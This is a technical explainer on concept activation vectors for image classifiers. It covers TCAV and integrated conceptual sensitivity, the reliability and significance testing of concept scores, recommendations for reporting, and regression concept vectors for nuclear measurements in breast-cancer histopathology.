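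Both photographs count as positive with the logit, but only the first does with the loss, so the same network and CAV give a score of 1 or 0.5 depending on which the code uses. In a network with two classes and one logit for each, the rate computed from the loss becomes (1 − p_k)(s_k − s_other), which has the same sign for every photograph, so the score is again 0 or 1.

### Findings on networks for everyday photographs

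Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They tested concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the classes. They computed scores at every layer of GoogLeNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3, and kept only results that passed a significance test.

Many of the results were as expected. "Red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, "Siberian husky" for dogsleds and "arms" for dumbbells. The significance test helped by removing a high score for "dotted" for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. In the layers that passed the test, "striped" was always the most important texture.

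Other results pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group's concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", an association that Stock and Cisse had found earlier but not measured. The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, whereas textures influenced the prediction in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues regard scores near the output as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction.

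These findings show that the method can find associations that nobody had labelled for the network. They are weaker as tests of the method, because nobody knows how much these networks rely on stripes or gender. Agreement with common sense makes a score plausible, but a network might still recognise zebras mostly by something else. The scores are also for relative CAVs, so they compare one racial group with the others. Since they ignore magnitude, the effect could be tiny.

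In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also altered images so that the network mistook them for zebras. One was essentially random noise, which the network classified as a zebra with 100% confidence. The TCAV scores for the altered images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. Kim and colleagues suggest that unusual scores could one day be used to flag manipulated images, but they tried only a simple attack and did not build a defence.

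### The caption experiment

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues used the captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from their saliency study. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". At 30% noise, each photograph had a 30% chance of getting a random caption, such as "rabbit", instead of the correct one. At 100%, the captions no longer helped to identify the class.

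Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions served as an approximate ground truth for how much it relied on the picture. Kim and colleagues then computed two kinds of CAV for each class, one for the image concept, using photographs of the class, and one for the caption concept, using pictures in which all the pixels outside the caption were shuffled. They could then compare the scores for both concepts with the accuracy on caption-free photographs.

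For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and the image concept had the higher TCAV score in all four networks. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose as the captions became noisier.

This is better evidence than the zebra's stripes, because the accuracy test does not involve a CAV. But it was an easy case, because the image concept consisted of photographs of the class itself. Its direction was bound to be close to whatever the network used to recognise that class in pictures. Clinical concepts are usually only one part of what defines a diagnosis. Although the score rose with the network's reliance on the picture for cucumbers, its definition does not guarantee this in general. A network that relies slightly on the picture for every cucumber would score as high as one that relies only on the picture.

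The saliency study with fifty online workers used the same networks, but only those with noise levels of 0% and 100%. Each worker saw the results for one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of saliency map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales and their own confidence on a five-point scale.

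Workers were correct 52% of the time overall, but they made some clear mistakes. For cabs, the network trained with reliable captions depended more on the picture, yet workers judged the caption more important. For the network trained with random captions, they saw no difference between the two. In more than half of the conditions, the ratings either did not differ significantly or favoured the wrong concept. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other kind did not, so a user would have needed to know in advance which kind to trust.

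Kim and colleagues contrast this with TCAV, whose scores identified the right concept. The comparison is uneven because they judged the saliency maps by what people understood from them and TCAV by its scores. They also gave TCAV the two candidate concepts, with examples of each. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show whether laypeople would understand them better than saliency maps.

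### Explaining one patient's prediction

A score for a whole class doesn't tell a doctor why the network flagged a particular patient. The patient's own conceptual sensitivity doesn't either, because it measures how the prediction would change if the activation moved further towards the concept. Suppose the network's output is h = a₁ × a₂, where a₂ represents microaneurysms, and the concept direction is (0, 1). A patient at (3, 0) has a sensitivity of 3 but no microaneurysms, so microaneurysms can't be the reason for the prediction.

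Schrouff and colleagues raise the related problem that a high sensitivity shows that the gradient and the CAV point in similar directions, but not how large a role the concept played. Moving towards the concept might raise the predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

Their solution is based on integrated gradients, a method that explains a prediction by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. The results for all pixels add up exactly to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

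Schrouff and colleagues apply this procedure to a layer's activations and to the direction of a concept. If **a′** is the activation for the baseline, the integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

ICS = (**a** − **a′**)·**v** × ∫₀¹ ∇h(**a′** + u(**a** − **a′**))·**v** du

The first factor is the distance between the input and the baseline along the concept's direction. The integral is the average conceptual sensitivity on the line between them. In the experiments, h is the predicted probability instead of the logit.

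With h = a₁ × a₂ and a baseline of (0, 0), the patient at (3, 0) now gets an ICS of 0 for the direction (0, 1), because the first factor is 0. For a patient at (3, 1), the first factor is 1 and the sensitivity rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the line, averaging 1.5, so the ICS is 1.5. The direction (1, 0) also gets 1.5. The two scores add up to 3, which is the full difference in h between this patient and the baseline.

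The scores add up here only because the two directions are perpendicular and there are no others. The diagonal (1, 1)/√2 has an ICS of 4, which is more than the whole difference. Schrouff and colleagues note that ICS lacks completeness and has no fixed upper limit, although they rarely saw values above 1. CAVs for related clinical findings often overlap, so a doctor should not read a list of ICS scores as percentages of the diagnosis.

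A positive ICS means that the input's position along the concept's axis raised the prediction relative to the baseline, but that position may reflect a lack of the concept. For the grade "no retinopathy", microaneurysms could have a positive ICS because the patient has none. Reversing **v** does not change the ICS for a given baseline, because **v** appears twice in the formula.

The same thing happens at the last layer of a two-class network. If the baseline is the nearest activation with a predicted probability of 0.5, Schrouff and colleagues show that

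ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the output weights, and p is the predicted probability. With p = 0.9 and an angle of 60 degrees, the ICS is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. An angle of 120 degrees gives the same result, although a step along that CAV would lower the prediction.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should represent a lack of information, but a network can make confident predictions for images that look empty to people. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. It gave a black image a 62% probability of showing a vertical bar, and a white image 100%. Scores measured against the white image therefore explain how a prediction differs from a confident answer of "vertical".

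They also propose a baseline that removes some of the concept from the input's own activation, **a′** = **a** − λ**v**. The line from baseline to input then runs parallel to the CAV, and the formula reduces to

ICS = h(**a**) − h(**a** − λ**v**)

This measure is the prediction minus what the prediction would be with less of the concept, which is close to what a doctor wants to know. But the result depends on the analyst's choice of λ, since a small λ makes every concept look unimportant and a large one makes almost any direction look relevant.

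Moving an activation along a CAV is not equivalent to removing a lesion from a photograph. There may be no image that produces the altered activation, and if there is one, it may not show what the analyst intended. Schrouff and colleagues found images that looked identical to the original but whose activations lay on the opposite side of the concept's boundary, and the network's prediction stayed the same.

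Wenkmann and Garreau list two other local versions of TCAV. CAVLI combines TCAV with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. Visual-TCAV also uses integrated gradients, and adds a saliency map that shows where the concept appears in the image.

### Tests with known answers

The network for vertical and horizontal bars also provided a test of TCAV. The bars were red or green, and colour was unrelated to the label. The network classified every test image correctly, and changing a bar's colour shifted the predicted probability by only 0.001 on average. Linear classifiers could still separate red from green perfectly using the activations at each of the three layers, and the TCAV score for colour was statistically significant at two of them.

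This can happen because a sensitivity of almost zero counts as much as a large one. When Schrouff and colleagues recomputed the CAVs from resampled data, the scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5.

To measure the problem, they trained a second network to recognise colour. They then took each concept's score in the network whose task required it and subtracted its highest score in the other network. For TCAV, the ideal difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The median differences for the two concepts at three layers were 0, 0, 1, 0.93, 0 and 1, and five of the six confidence intervals ran from 0 to 1. With average ICS instead of the TCAV score and a black baseline, the medians were between 0.33 and 0.56, and no interval included 0.

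A harder test used objects, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted onto scenes, such as bedrooms and bowling alleys. One ResNet-50 learned to recognise the objects and another the scenes. At the last layer, ICS distinguished relevant from irrelevant concepts well when the baseline removed part of the concept, with median differences of 0.73 to 0.92. The median differences were only 0.15 to 0.21 with a black baseline, and at most 0.02 two stages earlier in the network.

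Schrouff and colleagues attribute the small values to the number of dimensions. When they cut the number of training examples per dimension from 30 to 0.1 in the bars test, the difference fell from about 45% to 15%. With 60 photographs in each set, as in the earlier recipe, ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has about 0.001 examples for each of its 100,352 dimensions. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept images improved the results at most layers. A low ICS at an early layer may therefore only reflect a poor CAV.

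On ordinary photographs, ICS sometimes led to a different conclusion from TCAV. In the basketball test, "gender" and "race" had TCAV scores of 0.85 and 0.91, almost as high as the score of 1 for "ball" and "hoop". But their ICS scores were no different from those of meaningless vectors trained on shuffled labels. "Ball" had the highest ICS, followed by "hoop". This suggests that high TCAV scores for gender and race, such as those Kim and colleagues found, can come from very small effects, though Schrouff and colleagues caution that it does not prove the network free of bias.

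They also illustrate ICS with three zebra photographs taken from different distances. The closer the animal, the higher the score for "striped" and the lower the score for "horse". A local explanation should pick up this kind of difference between cases, though the researchers say they hand-picked the photographs.

### Who could predict the network's answers

Schrouff and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people predict what a network will do. The 78 participants were machine-learning researchers and practitioners, not clinicians, with an average of six to seven years of experience. Each participant saw 40 images, many of them ambiguous, and guessed whether an Inception network would label each one a zebra. All participants received basic facts about the network and some examples of its predictions.

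| Explanation | Participants | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

The global explanations, which showed the spread of ICS scores over many zebra photographs, did not help and may have done slight harm. Schrouff and colleagues say this may not have been a fair test of a global explanation, because the task concerned individual images, many of them unusual. Adding the ICS scores for each image clearly helped, and it made participants agree more about what the network would do.

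Part of the improvement may have come from participants guessing the network's answer from the size of the scores, without thinking about stripes or legs. ICS measures how far a prediction departs from the baseline's, so if every concept scores about zero, the network has probably not classified the image as a zebra. For example, an image of a cross between a donkey and a zebra had ICS scores of zero for every concept, and the network classified it as "not a zebra". Testing another group with the same scores but no concept names would have shown how much the concepts themselves contributed.

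Local explanations also helped least when the network was wrong. On the 11 images it misclassified, participants with local explanations guessed the network's answer 74% of the time, compared with 68% for each of the other groups, but the difference was not significant. Some participants wondered whether the six concepts covered everything the network used, and whether they could trust an explanation that was all zeros. A doctor faces the same doubt when no listed concept explains a diagnosis, because the network may have relied on something that nobody thought to test.

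## How stable a concept score is

A linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of photographs, so even a "concept" set of unrelated photographs yields a CAV and a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to screen out meaningless vectors, but the test is weaker than it looks. Two papers from 2026 help explain why scores vary from run to run and what to do about it.

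### The original significance test

The test repeats the whole analysis many times, typically 500. Each run keeps the concept set but uses a new random reference set, trains a new CAV and computes a new TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean of these scores with 0.5, the value expected from a direction with no consistent effect. With R runs, the test statistic is

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √R)

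The p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least this far from zero if the true mean were 0.5. Kim and colleagues accept a result if p is below α/2, where α is the significance level, so the threshold is 0.025 when α = 0.05. Halving α is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit false positives.

Correcting for two tests is not enough for most analyses. Someone who tests 20 concepts at nine layers runs 180 tests. If no concept had any effect, 4.5 tests would still pass on average. Correcting for all 180 would require a p-value below 0.0003.

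The p-value also depends on the number of runs. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten runs give t = 0.47 and a p-value of about 0.65, while 500 runs give t = 3.35 and a p-value of about 0.0009, even though the network, the concept and the size of the effect are the same. Extra runs require only computing time, so an analyst can make almost any departure from 0.5 significant by adding more.

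The test can also reject a concept that matters, because large effects in opposite directions can produce a mean score of 0.5.

### Five hundred runs, one concept set

A more serious problem is that all the runs use the same concept set. If the microaneurysm photographs all come from one clinic's camera, the scores can agree across 500 runs because of the camera. A significant result supports only the claim that, with these particular concept photographs, the average score over reference sets differs from 0.5.

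Even pure chance in the choice of concept photographs can pass the test. Take 60 random photographs as the "concept", draw 60 others as the reference set for each run, and use the difference of means at the layer just before the output. With output weights **w**, the sensitivity is

S = **w**·**μ**_concept − **w**·**μ**_reference

Both terms are averages over 60 random photographs, so both deviate from the population average by chance. Only the reference term changes between runs. Suppose the concept term is one standard error above the population average. The reference term then falls below the concept term in 84% of runs, and each of those runs gives a score of 1. The mean score is therefore near 0.84, which is highly statistically significant over 500 runs even though the "concept" is a random set of photographs.

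If the averages follow a normal distribution, the long-run mean score of a random concept set is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.025, about 36% of random concept sets would test as significant after ten runs (counting unanimous runs as significant) and about 90% after 500. The percentages would differ for other layers and classifiers, but adding runs cannot remove an error that every run shares.

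It is better to compare the concept's mean score with the mean scores of many random sets, each put through the same procedure in place of the concept set. In this example, 95% of random sets would have a mean score between 0.025 and 0.975, so only a score outside that range would be unusual.

### When the vector settles and the score does not

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how the results depend on N, the number of reference examples in a run. In their theory, they keep the concept set fixed and let N grow, because labelled examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. In Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, a concept has about 50 examples on average.

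They measure the variability of a CAV by adding up the variances of its entries. For the difference of means, the calculation takes one line. The concept mean is fixed, so all the variation comes from the reference mean, and the variance of an average of N independent examples is the variance of one example divided by N:

Var(**v**) = (sum of the variances of the reference activations' entries) / N

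Using ten times as many reference examples therefore cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The same holds for conceptual sensitivity, which is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries.

For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same 1/N rate in the limit of large N, under four assumptions:

- The reference activations surround the mean of the concept activations in every direction.
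- The classifier's constant term falls at a particular rate as the two sets become more unequal in size.
- The weight vector converges to a fixed limit.
- Extreme activations are rare enough for certain averages to be finite.

The proof relies heavily on the third assumption, which is that the vector settles, so it only has to establish how fast. The proof also concerns an unlimited number of reference examples, whereas the experiments used between 10 and 300.

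The experiments covered images, census records, text and models that combine images with text. For each number N of reference examples, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 CAVs, measured how much they varied, and fitted the curve a/N + b. If the variance falls as 1/N, b should be close to zero. At one layer of ResNet-50, the fitted variance of CAVs computed by difference of means fell from 0.41 with 10 reference images to 0.014 with 300. For logistic regression, it fell from 0.62 to 0.083.

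For the linear SVM, which is the default in the original TCAV code, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.55. Wenkmann and Garreau say that every method approximately follows the 1/N trend, but the fit for the SVM has a floor of 0.54, which does not support that claim. Part of the floor may come from the training procedure, which visits the examples in random order. An analyst who uses the default classifier cannot count on extra reference images to make the vector more stable.

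In many settings, the variance of TCAV scores fell at first and then levelled off, even where the CAV kept improving. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is at or near zero. A slight turn of the CAV changes the sign of their sensitivity, and the score depends only on signs. Because all inputs in a run share one CAV, borderline inputs can change sign together, so testing more photographs of the class may not average the changes out.

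They argue this point from intuition and experiment, without a full proof. Strictly, only an input whose sensitivity tends to exactly zero keeps switching forever. If the limit is close to zero but not equal to it, the input eventually settles, though it may need far more than 300 reference examples.

How much this matters varies widely. With logistic regression, the fitted floors for two layers of ResNet-50 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.02 in the score, and few analysts would worry about variation that small. In a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, the SVM gave floors of about 0.23 for the concept "female" and 0.31 for "male" at one layer, which can turn a score of 0.7 into one of 0.4. With the difference of means, the fitted floor at one layer of a text classifier was almost zero.

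More reference images also do nothing about the concept set. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples, which gives the difference of means the covariance

Cov(**v**) = **Σ**_concept / n_c + **Σ**_reference / n_r

If the concept and reference sets each contain 60 photographs and their activations are equally variable, half of the variance comes from the concept photographs. Raising the reference set to 600 photographs cuts the total variance by 45%, and even an infinite reference set would cut it by only 50%. In separate experiments by Wenkmann and Garreau, larger concept sets also generally gave more stable vectors and sensitivities.

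### One photograph's vote

Schnoor and colleagues trace the instability of scores to the counting rule, under which a photograph's vote jumps from 0 to 1 as its sensitivity passes zero. They analyse it with a simple model of a single photograph. The photograph is fixed, but its computed sensitivity S varies with the examples used to train the CAV. The model assumes that S follows a normal distribution:

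S ~ N(μ, τ²), with τ = σ/√N

Here μ is the true sensitivity, meaning the average over all possible samples, and τ is the standard error. N now counts all the examples, from both sets. With Φ again standing for the S-shaped normal curve, the vote has

mean p = Φ(μ/τ) and variance p(1 − p)

If the concept has no effect on this photograph, μ is 0 and p is 0.5. The variance of the vote is then 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst uses. More examples bring S closer to zero, but it remains equally likely to be positive or negative.

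If μ is positive but only 0.4 standard errors from zero, the expected vote is Φ(0.4) = 0.655, and its variance is 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226. The correct vote is 1, so the analyst gets the sign wrong about a third of the time. More data does help in this case. With 25 times as many examples, μ would be 2 standard errors from zero, and the vote would be correct 98% of the time.

The usual remedy is to divide the examples into batches, train a CAV on each and average the votes, a method Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. With five batches, each CAV has a fifth of the data, so its standard error is √5 times as large and μ is only 0.4/√5 = 0.18 standard errors from zero. The expected vote drops to Φ(0.18), or about 0.571. Averaging five independent votes divides the variance by five, to 0.571 × 0.429 / 5 = 0.049. Splitting the data makes the result much less variable but moves its expected value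 towards 0.5.

### Replacing the vote with a smooth score

The smooth score that Schnoor and colleagues propose in place of the vote, α-TCAV, needs only one CAV, trained on all the examples:

score for one photograph = Φ(κS/τ)

This is the earlier Φ(αS) with α = κ/τ. Dividing by τ expresses the sensitivity in standard errors, and κ sets how steep the curve is. Two values of κ have a clear interpretation.

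The first, κ = 1/√(s − 1), reproduces the average result of Multi-TCAV with s batches. With five batches, each gives a sensitivity with variance 5τ², and their average, the pooled sensitivity S, has variance τ². A single batch therefore varies around S with variance 5τ² − τ² = 4τ², or a standard deviation of 2τ. Given S, the probability that a batch's sensitivity is positive is Φ(S/(2τ)), which is the formula with κ = 1/2. The analyst gets the expected result of the five batches without training five CAVs, and avoids the noise of the particular split.

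The other value, κ = 1, gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. This Bayesian interpretation assumes that every value of μ was equally plausible before the data were seen. After observing S, the analyst's belief about μ is a normal distribution centred on S with standard deviation τ, and the share of it above zero is Φ(S/τ). A sensitivity one standard error above zero gives a probability of 0.84. The result equals one minus the p-value of a one-sided test and has the same limitation. It measures confidence in the sign of the effect, not its size, so even a tiny positive effect gets a value near 1 with enough data.

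The table shows the model applied to two photographs, whose true sensitivities are 0.4 and 2 standard errors above zero. The error is the average squared distance from the correct vote of 1.

| Method | Mean at 0.4 | Variance at 0.4 | Error at 0.4 | Error at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, ordinary vote | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 | 0.023 |
| Five CAVs, averaged votes | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 | 0.065 |
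| One CAV, κ = 1/2 | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 | 0.050 |
| One CAV, κ = 1 | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 | 0.023 |

For the weak effect, the ordinary vote is clearly the worst, but the other three barely improve on always answering 0.5, which would give an error of 0.25. For the stronger effect, splitting the data nearly triples the error of the ordinary vote, because the smaller batches lack evidence that the full sample contains. κ = 1 does reasonably well in both cases.

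With the difference of means, τ is easy to estimate. Each example gives one number, the dot product of its activation and the photograph's gradient. The sensitivity S is the average of these numbers in the concept set minus their average in the reference set, and τ is the standard error of that difference. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.6, the variance is 6 in both sets, and each set has 60 examples, then S = 0.4 and τ = √(6/60 + 6/60) = 0.447, so S/τ = 0.894. The score is 0.81 with κ = 1 and 0.67 with κ = 1/2. This τ includes the chance variation in the concept set, which the original 500 runs leave out.

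To score a class, the analyst repeats the calculation with each photograph's own gradient and standard error, then averages the scores. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, with the matching value of κ, this average has the same mean as Multi-TCAV and no larger variance. The proof accounts for all the photographs sharing one CAV.

These results rest on several assumptions. The examples must be independent draws, the computed sensitivities must be normally distributed, and τ must be known, though in practice the analyst estimates it. The pooled CAV must also equal the average of the batch CAVs, which is true for a difference of means with equal batches but not in general for an SVM. The photographs under test must not have been used to train the CAV. τ measures only chance variation among examples collected in the same way, so a biased concept set would still give a wrong result that appears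 reliable.

### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs labelled with species and visual attributes. They used ten attributes, ten species, three versions of a network, and sample sizes of 40, 160 and 400 examples. For each combination, they drew the examples 250 times and computed every kind of score from the same draws. Multi-TCAV split each draw into five batches, so at the smallest sample size each of its CAVs had only eight examples.

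The true direction of each attribute is unknown, so it was approximated by two versions of a CAV computed from a larger pool of photographs. The pooled version was the mean activation for all birds with the attribute minus the mean for all birds without it. Because an attribute is more common in some species than in others, this difference can include other features of those species. The balanced version took the difference within each species and then averaged over species.

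The ordinary TCAV score varied most between draws. The matched setting varied least, and its error stayed close to Multi-TCAV's, as the theory predicts. The probability setting agreed best with the signs from the pooled direction, while the matched setting was generally better with the balanced one. This makes sense because a conservative score has less error when the CAV's direction is somewhat wrong. For some of the smoothed methods, the error against the balanced direction rose slightly with more examples, as the CAV converged to a direction that differed from the target.

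Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so it adds little for an analyst who only wants to know which of several well-separated concepts has the highest score. The choice between the pooled and the balanced direction mattered more. For some attributes and species, the two directions gave considerably different shares of positive sensitivities. Both targets were CAVs, so the experiment tests whether a small sample gives the same result as a large one, not whether either result describes the network correctly.

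### Split the examples or pool them?

The two papers give opposite advice on getting stable scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of reference examples each. They recommend one large sample only for applications that need the vector itself, such as steering a network's output. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the data in every case.

Much of the disagreement arises because the papers compared different things. Wenkmann and Garreau found that averaged votes had lower variance than the vote of a single CAV. They did not test a smooth score, and variance does not measure the pull towards 0.5. They also split only the reference examples, so every run used the same concept set and their results do not measure the variation due to the choice of concept set.

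The case for pooling is stronger, at least for the difference of means, where the analyst can estimate τ directly. The theory is less informative for an SVM, and repeated runs are still a reasonable way to measure how much the score varies. With either method, retraining is more useful for measuring uncertainty than for producing a smaller p-value.

### Reporting a score

A reader can judge a TCAV score only if the analyst reports how it came about. A short report would contain the following:

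- The number of concept examples, reference examples and tested inputs, and where each set came from. The concept set deserves the most detail, since no number of retrainings corrects a bad one.
- The method for computing the CAV, including any rescaling of activations and the strength of the penalty on large weights. In the census network, Wenkmann and Garreau found that both affected how much the results varied between runs, whereas the random starting point of the training hardly mattered.
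- The layer, and the scores at the other layers tested. *Explaining Explainability* (2025) lists inconsistency across layers among the main properties of CAVs that can mislead users.
- The stability of the vector. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a paper on language models, refitted each vector 20 times with a random 20% of the examples left out and averaged the cosine similarities between the results. They ignored the sign of the similarity, but a TCAV analyst should keep it, because a reversed vector reverses the conclusion. The refits share most of their data, so a high value is only a minimum requirement.
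- The number of repeats, what changed between them, and the spread of the scores. One good procedure is to resample both the concept set and the reference set, recompute the score a few hundred times and give the range that contains the middle 95%. Unlike a standard error, this range does not shrink just because the analyst adds more repeats.
- The scores of random concept sets that went through the same procedure, and the total number of concepts and layers tested, including those that showed nothing.

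## Regression concept vectors for measured quantities

A CAV needs one set of images that show a concept and another set that do not. This works well for a microaneurysm, which a photograph either contains or lacks, but poorly for the size of a cell nucleus, because every nucleus has a size and sizes vary continuously. Singh and colleagues make the same point about texture and shape, which also need a continuous scale. Regression concept vectors (RCVs) let an analyst use such measurements directly.

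One could apply TCAV to nuclear area by choosing a cut-off, say 50 square micrometres, and using tissue patches with larger nuclei as the concept set. Patches with average areas of 49 and 51 would get opposite labels, while patches with 51 and 90 would get the same one. Even with the cut-off at the median, the labels capture only 64% of the variance of a normally distributed measure. Experts also disagree about where to put a cut-off. In retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, much of the disagreement about severe cases arises because ophthalmologists use different cut-offs for vessel abnormality.

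### From a measurement to a direction

Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced TCAV's classifier with a linear regression. The analyst measures the concept in each image, for example by averaging the areas of all the nuclei in a patch of tissue. She runs the same patches through the network up to a chosen layer and looks for weights **w** that predict the measure c from the activation:

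c ≈ **w**·**a**

Least squares finds the weights **w** that minimize the sum of squared errors. Dividing **w** by its length gives the RCV, **v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖. The method needs no reference set because patches with small nuclei provide the contrast.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers and the fitted weights are (20, 10). For the activation (1, 2), the predicted area is 20 + 20 = 40. The weight vector has length 22.4, and dividing by that length gives the RCV, (0.89, 0.45). A step of length 1 along the RCV raises the predicted area by 22.4, more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The RCV is a filter in the sense of the earlier section, because it is used to predict the measure from the activations. Like a classifier's normal, it can therefore give an effect the wrong sign.

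The sensitivity of one prediction is again a directional derivative:

S = ∇f(**a**)·**v**

Here f is the network's probability that the patch shows a tumour. Because **v** has been scaled to length 1, the sensitivity must be divided by the length of **w** to give the change in probability per square micrometre. In the example, 0.05 / 22.4 is about 0.0022, so nuclei with a predicted area 10 square micrometres larger would go with a probability about 2.2 percentage points higher. A pathologist can interpret this number more easily than the sensitivity, but the scores that Graziani and colleagues built from the sensitivities do not use it.

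### Why confident predictions count for less

TCAV differentiates the logit, whereas Graziani and colleagues differentiated the probability. For a network with a single output, f = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and the chain rule gives

∇f = f(1 − f) ∇h

The factor f(1 − f) is largest at a probability of 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as the network becomes confident. The table shows three patches whose logits all increase at a rate of 2 along the RCV.

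| Probability of tumour | f(1 − f) | Sensitivity of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.02 |

This is reasonable for measuring how far the probability can still move, but it means that the clearest tumours, where a pathologist would most expect enlarged nuclei to matter, contribute almost nothing to an average. The factor is always positive, so it never changes the sign of a sensitivity, and the TCAV score is the same with either output. It does affect any summary that uses the size of the sensitivities.

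### The Br score

Graziani and colleagues proposed such a summary, the bidirectional relevance score, or Br. It multiplies the quality of the regression by the mean sensitivity μ and divides by the standard deviation σ of the sensitivities:

Br = R² × μ/σ

R² compares the regression's errors with those of a constant guess, the mean measure c̄. If ĉ is the predicted measure,

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

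R² equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean. A positive Br means that larger values of the measure raise the probability on average, and a negative Br means that they lower it. Br is closer to 0 when the RCV fits badly or the sensitivities are inconsistent. After computing Br for every concept, Graziani and colleagues divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.

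| Concept | R² | Mean | Standard deviation | Br | Rescaled Br |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −2.7 | −1 |

A and B have the same average effect, but B's effect varies so much from patch to patch that its score is a quarter of A's. C has a smaller average effect than either but the most extreme score, because its effect is consistent and its RCV fits well.

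The rescaled values depend on which concepts the analyst tested. Without C, concept A would score 1 and B would score 0.25, although the network and the two concepts are unchanged. At least one concept always gets 1 or −1, even if none of them matters. Rescaled scores therefore can't be compared between papers, or between two networks unless the analyst divides both sets by the same number.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a concept with a small effect a large Br. Suppose a fourth concept has an R² of 0.8, a mean sensitivity of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.001. Its Br is 0.8 × 20 = 16, and including it shrinks A to 0.06, B to 0.02 and C to −0.17, even though its effect is by far the smallest of the four. Br grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

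Graziani and colleagues introduced Br partly because TCAV ignores the magnitude of sensitivities. But Br measures magnitude only relative to spread, so multiplying every sensitivity by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged because μ and σ grow by the same factor. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, μ/σ contains the same information as the TCAV score, which is then Φ(μ/σ). Concepts A, B and C would have TCAV scores of 0.98, 0.69 and 0.001. In that case, Br adds only the factor R² and an unbounded scale.

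At the layer just before the output, the score breaks down altogether. There the logit is a weighted sum of the activations with weights **u**, so the sensitivity of a patch is f(1 − f) × (**u**·**v**). Only the first factor differs between patches, and the second cancels when one divides the mean by the standard deviation. All that remains of the concept's relation to the output is its sign:

Br = ± R² × mean of f(1 − f) / standard deviation of f(1 − f)

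The last fraction is the same for every concept, so at this layer Br ranks concepts only by how well the layer encodes them. A measure with almost no influence on the output scores as high as one that determines it, if both have the same R². With the logit instead of the probability, the standard deviation is zero and Br is infinite for every concept with any effect. An analyst can avoid these problems by reporting R², the mean and the standard deviation separately.

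### Cell nuclei in breast cancer

In the 2018 experiment, a network classified small patches from microscope slides as tumour or normal tissue. Graziani and colleagues took a ResNet101 already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on more than 40,000 patches from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two public collections of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. The network correctly classified 92.4% of patches from unseen patients. A competing patch classifier trained on 600,000 patches had reached 98.7%.

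For the concepts, they turned to a different dataset, in which annotators had drawn the outlines of more than 21,000 nuclei in several organs. They extracted 300 patches of breast tissue from it and computed six measures per patch, chosen to reflect what the Nottingham grading system calls nuclear pleomorphism, the variation of nuclei in size, shape and texture. Three describe shape:

- area, the average size of the nuclei
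- eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for an elongated ellipse
- the Euler number, which counts the connected parts of a shape and subtracts the holes.

The other three measures describe texture inside the nuclei and are calculated from a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs in neighbouring pixels. Contrast is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly in grey level. Correlation is high when one pixel's grey level predicts its neighbour's. Angular second moment (ASM) is high when a few pairs account for most of the counts, as in a uniform texture.

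The regressions worked for area and the three texture measures in most layers, starting with the early ones. They failed for eccentricity and the Euler number. R² was unstable for both and averaged close to zero for the Euler number. An intact nucleus without holes always has an Euler number of 1, so there may have been little variation to predict.

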